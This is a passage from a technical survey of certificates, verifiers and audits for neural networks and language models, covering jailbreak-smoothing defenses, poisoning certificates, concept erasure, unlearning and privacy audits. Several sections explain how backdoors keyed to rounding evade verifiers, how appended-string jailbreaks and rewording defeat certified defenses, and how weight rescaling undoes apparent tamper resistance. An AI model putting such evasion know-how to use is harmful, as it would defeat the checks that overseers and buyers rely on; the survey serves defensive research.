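Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0, because the computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) added neurons that calculate such sums to a network that reads handwritten digits. Depending on the result, these neurons switch on a hidden behaviour. One version of the network got 98.11% of test digits right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, on a GPU, got 0.11% right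 when it processed pictures one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the best hidden of the three backdoors that depend on the order of operations. More exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the released network would still round. A verifier can avoid the problem by matching the precision, rounding and order of operations of the system that will run the network, but on many systems the order varies from run to run.

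A network is unlikely to contain such neurons by accident, so the danger is greatest when its supplier has a reason to deceive whoever checks it. A certificate should therefore name the hardware, software and number format it applies to, and a developer who later compresses the model to a smaller format needs a new certificate.

Rounding caused trouble for VNN-COMP too. Under earlier rules, a counterexample could miss the stated conditions by a small tolerance and still count, so two tools could give contradictory answers and both count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to meet its conditions exactly. If the output misses its conditions by up to 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

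### Certificates for language models

A developer would like to prove that no prompt leads a language model to a certain kind of answer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every prompt in such a set. Verification therefore needs a set of inputs with structure to exploit, such as the sentences of a formal grammar.

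Calculating bounds is also harder for these models. Transformers are more difficult to verify than classic networks because their attention layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the input and then apply softmax, another non-linear function (*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, 2026). *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) verifies individual layers because current verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of the attention in the first two layers of the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, using five samples of text. Neither of the last two results bounds the model's final output.

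In many cases, even a better verifier could not certify that a language model's output will stay the same, because the output does change. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, GPT-2's next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases. Many such changes are harmless, so a guarantee that the text stays the same is usually the wrong one. A claim that a modification prevents some behaviour needs a guarantee about a judgement on the text, such as whether the model refused.

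Verifiers can check small classifiers that screen a language model's inputs. One VNN-COMP benchmark contains two such filters with about 4,000 weights each, one for medical questions and one for users who ask whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks the filter on every point in the smallest box that contains a set of paraphrases. α,β-CROWN proved correctness on 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. The proofs don't cover new paraphrases that fall outside the boxes, and a counterexample may be a list of numbers that no sentence produces.

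Certificates for complete language models mostly rely on voting. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that Gaussian noise is not well defined for words. Its method instead randomly removes parts of the user's query and leaves the developer's instructions intact. In the simplest form of this idea, suppose each copy keeps 10 of a query's 100 words and an adversary has rewritten 5 of the 100. About 58% of the copies contain none of the rewritten words, so the adversary can shift the vote by at most 42 percentage points. A refusal that would have won more than 92% of the vote without the rewriting therefore keeps its majority. If the adversary rewrites 20 words, only about 10% of the copies contain none of them, and no certificate is possible.

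A copy of a text that keeps only a tenth of its words rarely makes sense. *CluCERT* (2025) criticizes earlier smoothing methods for disrupting grammar and meaning, and swaps words for synonyms instead. It first removes less informative words, then calculates the certified radius on the rest. The guarantee then covers synonym swaps but not other ways of phrasing the request.

Some attacks append a string of characters to a forbidden request to make the model comply. SmoothLLM, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes, makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each and goes with the majority of the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that the attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails once at least k characters of the added string have changed. For Llama 2, the average attack prompt had 168 characters, 95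 of them in the added string. If SmoothLLM changes 8 characters in each copy of such a prompt, an attack with k = 2 fails on about 99% of copies and is blocked, while one with k = 8 fails on only about 1% and succeeds. The developer can't measure k for an attack that nobody has invented yet, and an attack in ordinary prose may well still work after a few characters change. The guarantee therefore depends on the adversary's choices, which makes it weaker than one that rests on an assumption about the model.

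Certificates against poisoning cover changes to the training data. The developer trains a voting ensemble on separate shards, as in SISA, so one changed record affects only one model. If that model switches its vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, the winner's lead shrinks by 2. An answer that leads by at least 2k + 1 votes therefore cannot be overturned by k changes. With 50 models and a vote of 35 to 15, the answer stays the same after any 9 changes to the data, including the deletion of 9 records.

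*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) adapts this to text, where each token affects all the later ones. Its method can certify that a particular harmful output will not win, instead of requiring the whole answer to stay the same. Suppose the 50 models are choosing a medical dose, with 20 votes for "2.2", 16 for the harmless "2.1" and 2 for the dangerous "2.3". The winner could change after 2 changes to the data, but "2.3" can't win even after 8. This is closer to what people mean by prevention, though someone has to list the harmful outputs in advance. The developer also has to train 50 language models, each on a fiftieth of the data, and an adversary who can publish web pages may be able to make far more than 8 changes.

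All the certificates for prompts assume that the adversary keeps most of the original wording. People who want forbidden instructions can ask in another language, spread the request over several messages or present it as fiction. These prompts share few words with any prompt the developer certified.

### Proofs of safety in general

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious use of proofs, in which developers combine a mathematical model of the AI system's surroundings, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification. They argue that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards and that AI systems may soon be at least as critical to safety, so above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in the system's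 safety. They think that this is feasible and that such systems could remain competitive.

Critics such as Dickson (2024) object that a proof concerns a mathematical model, while the harm happens in the physical world. The VNN-COMP benchmarks contain small examples of this problem. One tests whether a controller keeps a flying drone stable, but models the drone's motion with a second neural network trained to approximate it. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The proofs hold for the approximation, and a real drone may move differently. In another benchmark, a generator network produces pictures of a vehicle at a given distance, and the verifier checks whether a second network estimates the distance correctly. A real camera can take pictures that the generator never produces.

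A second objection has been that formal proofs take experts years of work. This objection is much weaker now that AI systems write long machine-checked proofs. AI can also write the verifiers. Two developers used Claude Code to produce Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in VNN-COMP 2026, solving 3,108 problems to the winner's 3,164. Machine-checked proofs also don't require anyone to trust whoever wrote them. Verifying large networks still takes a lot of computation, but it is reasonable to expect further progress.

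Harm remains hard to specify even if proofs become easier to produce. A rule for aircraft can be a set of inequalities about distance and speed. Nobody has a comparable formula for "helps someone build a weapon", which depends on what the reader already knows and intends to do. A developer could use another neural network to check the answers and prove that it never flags one, but the proof would not rule out harmful answers that this network mistakenly accepts. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal is therefore most convincing for systems with a narrow task and measurable failures, and least convincing for a general chatbot.

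Some useful prevention claims avoid this difficulty because they concern actions instead of meaning. If an AI agent must never transfer more than $1,000, the developer can put a short program between the model and the bank to reject larger payments. Ordinary software verification can prove that program correct, and the proof holds whatever the network outputs, as long as the agent has no other way to reach the bank.

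## Proofs that information has been erased

Certificates for prompts fail when the adversary rewords the request. Erasing the information would avoid this problem, since no wording can extract what a network does not contain. Researchers can prove that a simple classifier can no longer learn anything about a chosen concept from a network's internal activity. But the proof doesn't cover more complex classifiers, and even complete erasure doesn't limit how quickly someone with the weights can retrain the network.

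### Equal averages

As a network processes an input, each layer turns it into a list of numbers called a representation. The representation of a short biography, for example, often reveals the person's gender. A linear classifier predicts a concept such as gender from a weighted sum of these numbers. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) showed how to change representations so that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess.

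The guarantee holds exactly when every class has the same average representation. Suppose the classes are women and men. A linear classifier's average score for the women equals its score for their average representation, and likewise for the men, so if the two average representations are equal, both groups get the same average score. Under any convex measure of error, variation in scores around their average cannot reduce the expected error within either group, so the classifier does no better than one that gives everyone the same score. If the average representations differ, varying the constant score slightly along the direction of the difference lowers the standard classification loss.

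Convexity here concerns how the error depends on the classifier's score, not the shape of the network's training loss. The proof therefore works for representations from a deep network. LEACE replaces each representation x with

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation. W transforms the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ reverses W. With two classes, LEACE removes one direction. LEACE changes the representations the least of all linear edits that make the class averages equal.

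Belrose and colleagues tested erasing gender information from the representations of biographies in BERT, an older language model. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted people's professions from these representations fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often it recognized the right profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158. A developer who erases gender in this way can't conclude that later decisions will treat men and women alike.

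### Four points in two dimensions

Suppose group A consists of the points (−2, 1) and (2, 1), and group B of (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the second coordinate identifies the group. LEACE sets that coordinate to 0 for every point. This leaves group A at −2 and 2 on a line and group B at −1 and 1, so both groups average 0. A classifier that checks whether a point is more than 1.5 away from 0 still identifies the group every time.

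Even a linear classifier can still do better than a constant guess. If it assigns everything to the right of 1.5 to group A and everything else to group B, it gets three of the four points right, whereas a constant guess gets two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the number of mistakes is not a convex loss. Logistic regression, which minimizes a convex loss, would produce a constant guess here.

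*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) uses a similar example and proposes a stronger edit that maps the members of one group exactly onto those of the other, so that no classifier can tell them apart. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that protecting against every classifier is generally intractable without destroying other useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a representation could hide the concept as encryption hides a message.

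### What other classifiers recover

A linear classifier with more than two labels can also recover an erased concept. It calculates one linear score per label and picks the label with the highest score. In the four-point example, three labels are enough to divide the line into left, middle and right. Points labeled "left" or "right" belong to group A and points labeled "middle" belong to group B, so the label identifies the group that LEACE was supposed to hide.

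*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) analysed this problem before LEACE appeared. It proved that the predictions of a two-label classifier cannot leak the concept if the classifier reports only two possible levels of confidence. With more labels, the predictions can leak it completely. In a test on BERT representations of biographies with an earlier erasure method, classifiers with four to eight labels recovered gender almost perfectly. These classifiers were trained to do so, and an ordinary classifier may leak much less. The result still matters for language models because their last step is a choice among tens of thousands of tokens.

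*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures what information remains after LEACE is applied to representations of celebrity photographs from four image models. Each score is the probability that an attacker ranks a random person with an attribute above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the data used to calculate the edit, linear attackers scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. On new faces, they scored between 0.538 and 0.554, and small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903. A developer who reports only the 0.5 has not shown how well the erasure works on new data.

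In their second test, a hospital shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. In the data, 88% of images with a tube and 11% of images without a tube show a collapsed lung. A score of 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise would therefore average 0.88 for patients with tubes and 0.11 for the rest. LEACE forces the two averages to be equal, for example by lowering the score of every patient with a tube by 0.77. That makes the diagnosis less accurate, and among patients with the same diagnosis, the lower score reveals the tube.

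He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable whenever the concept and the permitted task are associated and the task remains linearly predictable. In the experiment, linear detection of collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731 on the same scale. The strongest attacker who saw only the representations detected tubes with a score of 0.804, less than the 0.886 that anyone could get from the diagnosis alone. The hospital could not conclude from this that the representations reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis, because an attacker still scored 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis. A variant of LEACE that equalizes the averages within each diagnosis raised linear detection of collapsed lungs to 0.865, but attackers did about as well as before, at 0.767.

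### Why zero information does not mean slow relearning

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only if the two are independent, in which case no classifier, linear or not, can predict one from the other. If a model with zero information about a harmful task were also slow to learn it, a developer who publishes the model's weights could certify its tamper resistance by proving that the information is absent. Such a certificate would be useful because further training often revives knowledge that unlearning methods seemed to have removed from language models.

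Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing information is not enough to certify that a model resists tampering. Their argument covers information in the weights about a particular set of harmful training data, and information in a representation about the right answers to a harmful task.

One example is a model that computes a·b·x from an input x and two weights, a and b. If an adversary multiplies a by 8 and divides b by 8, every output stays the same. The information in the weights doesn't change either, because anyone can reverse the rescaling. But a small gradient step changes the product a·b by an amount proportional to a² + b². This sum is 2 when a = b = 1 and about 64 when a = 8 and b = 1/8, so a step with the same learning rate changes the product about 32 times as much after the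 rescaling.

Transformers allow the same trick because their attention layers multiply two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. An adversary can multiply the query weights by α and divide the key weights by α without changing what the model does. This takes one pass over those weights and no training. A certificate based only on information gives the same minimum number of training steps for every rescaled version, so that minimum cannot exceed the number of steps the fastest version needs.

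The fastest version might still be slow. Rosati and colleagues rule this out as a general rule with a model that has one weight:

1. The input x is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the right answer is x itself.
2. The model outputs a·x, and the developer releases it with a = 0. The output is always 0, so it contains no information about the right answer.
3. With squared error, the loss is (a − 1)²/2, which has a slope of −1 at a = 0.
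4. One gradient step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model is right every time.

This weight need not have been trained on harmful data. The model can have other weights that perform a useful task and have learned only from safe data, so both kinds of information are zero. Relearning is fast because the input already contains the feature the task needs.

Zero information in a model's output does not determine whether gradient descent can teach the model a task. For example, a model that outputs a·b·x always outputs 0 when a = 0. If b = 1, it learns the task in one step. If b = 0, the slopes with respect to a and b are both zero, so gradient descent never changes either parameter.

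Information can also remain after the behaviour has almost vanished. Suppose a weight starts at 0, one harmful example moves it to 0.1 or −0.1 depending on the example's label, and each later safe example shrinks it by 10%. After 20 safe examples, the weight is about 0.012 or −0.012. Its effect on the output is tiny, but anyone who can read the weight can still tell the label with certainty from its sign.

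Rosati and colleagues also experimented with small language models. In one experiment, a layer with zero information reached 70% accuracy on a news classification task after one training step. When they divided the layer's inputs by 50, it took about 306 steps, and with slightly stronger scaling it did not reach 70% within 500 steps. An adversary can undo all of this apparent resistance by raising the learning rate.

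In another experiment, they scrubbed two news categories from a small BERT model. Relearning took 252 steps on average, compared with more than 1,000 for a network with random weights. But a pretrained BERT without the news training needed only 75, so general language skills were enough for fast learning. For one scrubbed model, rescaling the queries and keys cut relearning from 280 steps to 25.

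Erasure may still slow many attacks. Rosati and colleagues conclude that a certificate would have to prove a limit on the progress of the attack itself, and they leave open how to do this for deep networks.

### Filtering dangerous biology from the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the most prominent evidence that missing knowledge makes a model hard to retrain. It filtered dangerous biology out of the training data and trained models from scratch. The resulting models are close to the reference model that capability removal is meant to imitate, although filtering is not a post-hoc modification.

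A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from papers on risky biology. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for a final training phase. In that final phase, a weaker filter passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens.

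O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, 1,273 multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons. Three other language models could answer 405 of these correctly from the answer options alone, so the table separates them from the remaining 868. Guessing at random gives 25%.

| Model | All questions | Guessable questions | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
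| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The filtered models still did better than chance on the remaining questions. They fell to chance in a harder version of the test, where the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities.

They then attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of the biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a network's internal activity on harmful text. Ordinary training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

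Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an adversary who both retrained the model and supplied the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues warn that their attacks give only a lower limit on what an adversary could achieve. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle for attackers, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

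### The reanalysis

Rosati and colleagues downloaded the unfiltered and the strongly filtered model and rescaled both models' queries and keys. They then trained all the weights on 1,173 of the WMDP-Bio questions and kept 100 for testing. Each run had 293 updates of four questions, and they repeated the run three times with the questions in different orders. The table gives average accuracy at the end and the median number of updates before accuracy on the training questions first reached 60%.

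| Model | Scaling α | Training questions | Test questions | Updates to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 (none) | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Strong filter | 1 (none) | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Strong filter | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions, scoring 69.3% against 68.9%. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it relearn more slowly than the original filtered model, even though it had been trained on all the biology papers. A developer therefore can't attribute a difference in relearning speed to missing knowledge without checking how the weights are scaled.

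Rosati and colleagues call the original tamper resistance results "simply artifacts of the parameterization", which goes further than their evidence. By their own argument, they should have compared the fastest version of each model, but they sped up only the filtered model and slowed down only the unfiltered one. These runs therefore don't show whether the unfiltered model would also have learned faster at α = 8. On the test questions, rescaling closed 8.7 points of a 14.7-point gap. The remaining 6 points are six questions out of a hundred, too few to show whether filtering still gave an advantage.

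The attack was also very different from the original one. It used plain gradient descent at one learning rate, and rescaling may have a different effect with other training methods. The training and test questions came from the same benchmark, and models can guess nearly a third of its answers from the options alone, so some of the improvement may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology. The rescaled models did not go through the 10,000 steps of training on papers, so the result of that longer attack still stands for the models as released. O'Brien and colleagues can claim that their filtered models knew less at release and resisted far more retraining on biology papers than models protected after training, but this is much weaker than guaranteeing a minimum effort for every attack.

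### Removing hidden triggers without finding them

Suppose a tax authority buys a network that flags fraudulent returns, and the supplier has hidden a trigger in it, such as a particular way of writing the address, that makes any return pass. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can plant some triggers that no efficient test can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a buyer can sometimes remove such triggers without detecting them.

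Their simplest method works when the right answer is close to a linear function of the input. To estimate the answer for an input x*, the buyer picks two random points on a line through x*, runs the model on those points, and extends the trend to x*. If the points are 3 and 4 units away in the same direction and the answers are 7 and 9, the estimate at x* is 1. A trigger in x* has no effect because the buyer never runs the model on x* itself. The supplier may have corrupted the answers at a few other points, so the buyer repeats this with new random points and takes the median. Voting under noise would not help, because it uses inputs close to x*, where the supplier may have corrupted every answer.

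The number of queries does not grow with the number of input features, and the buyer needs no new labelled data. But extending a line magnifies small errors. In the basic theorem, a model with 1,000 input features must be accurate on most inputs to within 1/20,000 of the error the buyer will finally accept.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. For functions in that class, the buyer uses the suspect model only to learn which combinations of features matter, then estimates their weights from fresh data. As in certified unlearning, the guarantee compares the result with a reference that does not depend on what the buyer wants to remove.

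The proofs require the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the buyer can check with a modest random sample. They also assume that the supplier cannot influence the true answers, that a function of the required type closely approximates those answers, and, in the main theorems, that inputs are spread evenly over a known range. Nobody has shown that the next word in a sentence depends on the preceding text in such a simple way, so this method can't yet certify that a language model is free of hidden triggers.

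## Statistical audits of a claimed bound

A proof holds only under its assumptions, and developers often can't check whether a deep network satisfies them. An audit tests the proof's conclusion directly. The auditor runs the training or removal procedure, attacks the resulting models, and calculates the smallest ε compatible with how often the attack succeeds. If this exceeds the claimed ε, the claim is false. If it doesn't, the claim may still be false, because a better attack might have succeeded more often.

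### Membership inference

Most audits use membership inference. Networks tend to have a lower loss on examples they trained on, so the simplest attack guesses that an example was in the training data if its loss is below some threshold. A single threshold for all examples works badly, because an ordinary photograph has a low loss whether or not the network trained on it, while a photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair" has a low loss only if the network trained on it.

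A likelihood-ratio test therefore treats each example separately. Carlini and colleagues published the standard version, LiRA, in 2022. To test an example x:

1. The auditor trains many models with x and many without it.
2. For each model, the auditor converts the probability p of the correct label for x into a score, ln(p/(1 − p)).
3. The auditor fits one bell curve to the scores of the models trained with x and another to the scores of the rest.
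4. For the model under attack, the auditor divides the height of the first curve at the model's score by the height of the second. If the ratio is large, the guess is "member".

Suppose the scores follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, and average 4 with x and 2 without it. At a score of 4.5, the first curve is about 20 times as high as the second. If the curves are right, a test based on this ratio finds at least as many members as any other test of the same score at the same rate of false alarms, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

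Studies of unlearning often used weaker attacks. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (2024), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues found that evaluations using these attacks overestimated how well the methods protected deleted data. Attacks fitted to each example were much stronger, and some methods made certain examples safer while exposing others. An average score hides these differences. If an attack does no better than guessing on 990 of 1,000 deleted records but is always right about the other ten, its average accuracy is only 50.5%, even though those ten records have no protection.

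### From hit rates to a lower bound

The true-positive rate, TPR, is how often the attack answers "member" when x was in the training data. The false-positive rate, FPR, is how often it gives this answer when x was not. The definition of (ε, δ)-indistinguishability covers every set of possible results, including the set of all models for which the attack answers "member". A model lands in this set with probability TPR if x was in the data and with probability FPR if it was not, so a valid bound requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. Rearranging gives

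ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

The same reasoning for the answer "non-member" gives ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ)/(1 − TPR)). The auditor can use whichever bound is higher. The table applies the first formula to the two bell curves above, leaving out δ.

| Score needed for "member" | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 84% | 16% | 84% | 1.7 |
| 4.33 | 37% | 1% | 68% | 3.6 |
| 5.09 | 14% | 0.1% | 57% | 4.9 |

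The attack has its lowest accuracy at the strictest threshold, but that threshold gives the highest bound. The attack misses most members there, but the examples it labels as members almost always are. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much a model leaks.

The auditor has to estimate the true rates from a limited number of trials, usually with a Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains every rate reasonably compatible with the observed count. To be safe, the auditor puts the lowest plausible TPR and the highest plausible FPR into the formula. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the formula that uses these values.

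The number of trials limits what an auditor can conclude from even a perfect attack. Suppose an attack makes no mistakes in 1,000 trials with the example and 1,000 without it. An attack with a true FPR of 0.3% would still produce no false alarms in 1,000 trials about 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the FPR is below about 0.3% and, by the same reasoning, that the TPR is above about 99.7%. The resulting bound is ln(0.997/0.003), or about 5.8.

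| Trials of each kind | Highest ε that a perfect attack can support |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 8.1 |
| 100,000 | 10.4 |

In the simplest design, each trial is a complete training run. An auditor with a perfect attack would need about 9,000 runs of each kind to refute a claim of ε = 8.

An audit can refute a bound but can't confirm it. A claimed ε covers every dataset, every record and every possible test, while an audit covers only those the auditor chose. One clear violation disproves the claim, as when auditors measured a leakage of 3.46 from shuffled training with a reported ε of 1. A low measurement may mean the bound holds, but it can also come from a weak attack or too few trials.

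### Planted examples

Auditors of private training usually plant an artificial example, called a canary, and test whether they can detect it. The canary should affect the model as much as possible, because the guarantee has to hold for the most exposed record. Auditors also have to decide what the attacker can see and do. The proof for DP-SGD covers an attacker who sees every noisy update and can choose the canary's gradient directly. A more realistic attacker sees only the final model and can only add an ordinary input, such as an image.

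*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that earlier audits came within about 30% of the proved ε under several such assumptions, starting with the most powerful attacker. For that attacker, there is little room for a better proof. The study then tested the realistic attacker on small image models trained with a proved ε of 10, using 200 models with the canary and 200 without it for each audit.

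| Planted image | Measured ε, handwritten digits | Measured ε, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| An image altered until the model misclassifies it | 3.03 | 1.14 |
| An ordinary image with a wrong label | 2.45 | 0.47 |
| A pattern along the direction in which the data vary least | 3.46 | 2.93 |

On CIFAR-10, the measured ε differs by a factor of six depending on the canary. An auditor who tried only the mislabelled image could have concluded that the model leaks almost nothing.

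Even these figures rely on shortcuts that can inflate the result. One is to assume that the scores with and without the canary follow bell curves of equal width. For an attack with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 5%, the direct formula gives an ε of ln 10, or about 2.3. Under the bell-curve assumption, the same rates put the two averages 1.64 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an ε of about 7.9 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The assumption is exact for a single release with Gaussian noise, but it can fail for a trained network. Two audits of the same model can therefore give very different values of ε if they convert the hit rates differently.

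The study also tested a variant of DP-SGD that regularly drops the most unusual training examples, up to a tenth of the data in total. The variant has the same proved ε of 10, but its measured ε fell to between 0 and 0.69 for the six combinations in the table. As the study acknowledges, either the variant is more private than its proof shows or current audits can't detect the leak. The second explanation is plausible because the filter targets the kind of unusual example that auditors plant.

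A defence called HAMP shows how a model can pass a weak audit. It replaces the model's confidence values with uninformative ones but leaves the predicted labels unchanged, so the confidence values reveal little to an attacker. Another attack uses only the labels, querying the model on 18 shifted and mirrored copies of an image and recording which ones it classifies correctly. In the study's test, this attack identified 28.5% of the planted examples at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

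### Auditing in one run

Training a large model thousands of times is infeasible. In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed how to audit with one training run. The auditor prepares, say, 1,000 canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training, the auditor guesses every coin flip from the result. If δ = 0, each guess has a probability of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of being right. With 900 correct guesses, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate of correct guesses is at least 88%, which gives an ε of at least about 2.0. Guesses about the same model are not independent, so ordinary confidence intervals don't apply, but Steinke and colleagues proved a bound that remains valid.

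Their bound is tight when δ = 0 but loose for Gaussian noise, which always has a positive δ. With δ = 0.01 and more than 100 guesses, it can fail to show any leakage. Xiang and colleagues improved the analysis by using the full trade-off between false alarms and misses instead of a single (ε, δ) pair. They also account for auditors submitting only their most confident guesses, which ought to be more accurate than guesses picked at random. For a simple release with Gaussian noise, their measured ε comes close to the proved value with enough guesses. In their tests on DP-SGD, the measured ε was higher than with two earlier one-run methods.

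In *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the auditor sees every noisy update and measures how far it points in the canary's direction, instead of turning the evidence into yes-or-no guesses. The auditor adds up these measurements over T steps and divides by √T to get one score per canary. If the canary is absent, the score is pure noise with an average of zero. If it is present, the average is √T · qC, where q is the sampling rate and C the clipping limit. With 10,000 steps, q = 1%, C = 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the canary shifts the score by about one standard deviation. The auditor fits a bell curve to each group of scores and calculates the lowest ε compatible with both.

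On CIFAR-10 with a proved ε of 8, this method measured about 6.7, while two earlier one-run methods measured 4.7 and 3.3. The analysis assumes that the other examples contribute nothing in the canary's direction and that the canary's gradient always has the maximum length C. Agrawal and colleagues support the first assumption with measurements and enforce the second by planting an artificial gradient. A developer can use such an audit to find bugs in the code, but someone who can only query the finished model can't repeat it.

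For the most powerful attacker, the remaining gap between 6.7 and 8 is small. For an attacker who plants an image and sees only the final model, the gap is much larger, with measurements of 0.5 to 3.5 against a proved ε of 10. Keeping the intermediate updates secret may well provide real protection, but a developer who wants to guarantee an ε can quote only the proved value.

### An audit of removal methods

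Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, apply these ideas to data removal. Koloskova also co-developed noisy fine-tuning, one of the certified methods in the test. The audit works as follows:

1. The auditor sets aside a pool of data that may have to be removed and divides it into m batches. The retain set stays the same throughout.
2. For each run, the auditor picks half of the batches at random, trains a model on them and the retain set, and then applies the removal method to the chosen batches.
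3. From the resulting model, the auditor guesses which batches had been in the training data, with the option of abstaining on the less certain ones.

After a perfect removal, nothing distinguishes the chosen batches from the others, so about half of the guesses are right. The attacker knows both algorithms, the initial weights and the order of the data, but doesn't see the random noise or the model from before the removal. The auditor uses 50 runs to fit a likelihood-ratio test (or 50 for each possible choice of batches, when there are few enough choices), then scores the guesses on separate runs.

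Sarmasarkar and colleagues assume δ = 0 when they convert the number of correct guesses into ε. If every modified model is ε-close to the same retrained model, any two modified models are 2ε-close to each other. They therefore calculate a lower bound on 2ε and report half of it as the lower bound on ε.

They tested image classifiers on CIFAR-100 with a pool of 4,500 images, drawn at random or taken mostly from separate categories. They also trained a small network with about 825,000 weights to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays. For this network, the pool contained the lines of 33 of 300 roles, cut into 400 pieces. The table gives the measured lower bounds on ε. Ranges cover different settings of the same method.

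| Removal method | CIFAR-100, random images | CIFAR-100, separate categories | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based step | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Alternating descent on the retain set and ascent on the forget set | 96–101 | 0–66 | 0.17–14.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Ascent on the forget set, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Noisy fine-tuning (certified) | about 0 | about 0 | not tested |
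| Rewind-to-delete (certified) | close to 0 | close to 0 | not tested |

The values for the uncertified methods cover the removal of about 2,250 images together, so small leaks add up as they do under group privacy, and the values can't be compared directly with the much smaller ones for private training. By the audit's formula, a value of 142.5 corresponds to correct guesses for about 71% of 3,000 images. In an audit of single records, the same accuracy would support an ε of only about 0.9. That accuracy still shows that the method left clear traces of the data.

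The Hessian-based method by Zhang and colleagues has the highest value and comes with a proof. Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe this proof as valid only for convex losses. The original theorem also covers deep networks, but it requires damping larger than the norm of the Hessian, and the audited version added only 0.0005. The proof therefore doesn't apply to this network, and the method left more traces than simple heuristics with no guarantee. The value 142.5 refutes only claims with δ = 0. With this many batches, allowing a δ of even 10⁻¹⁰ would make the audit's formula useless.

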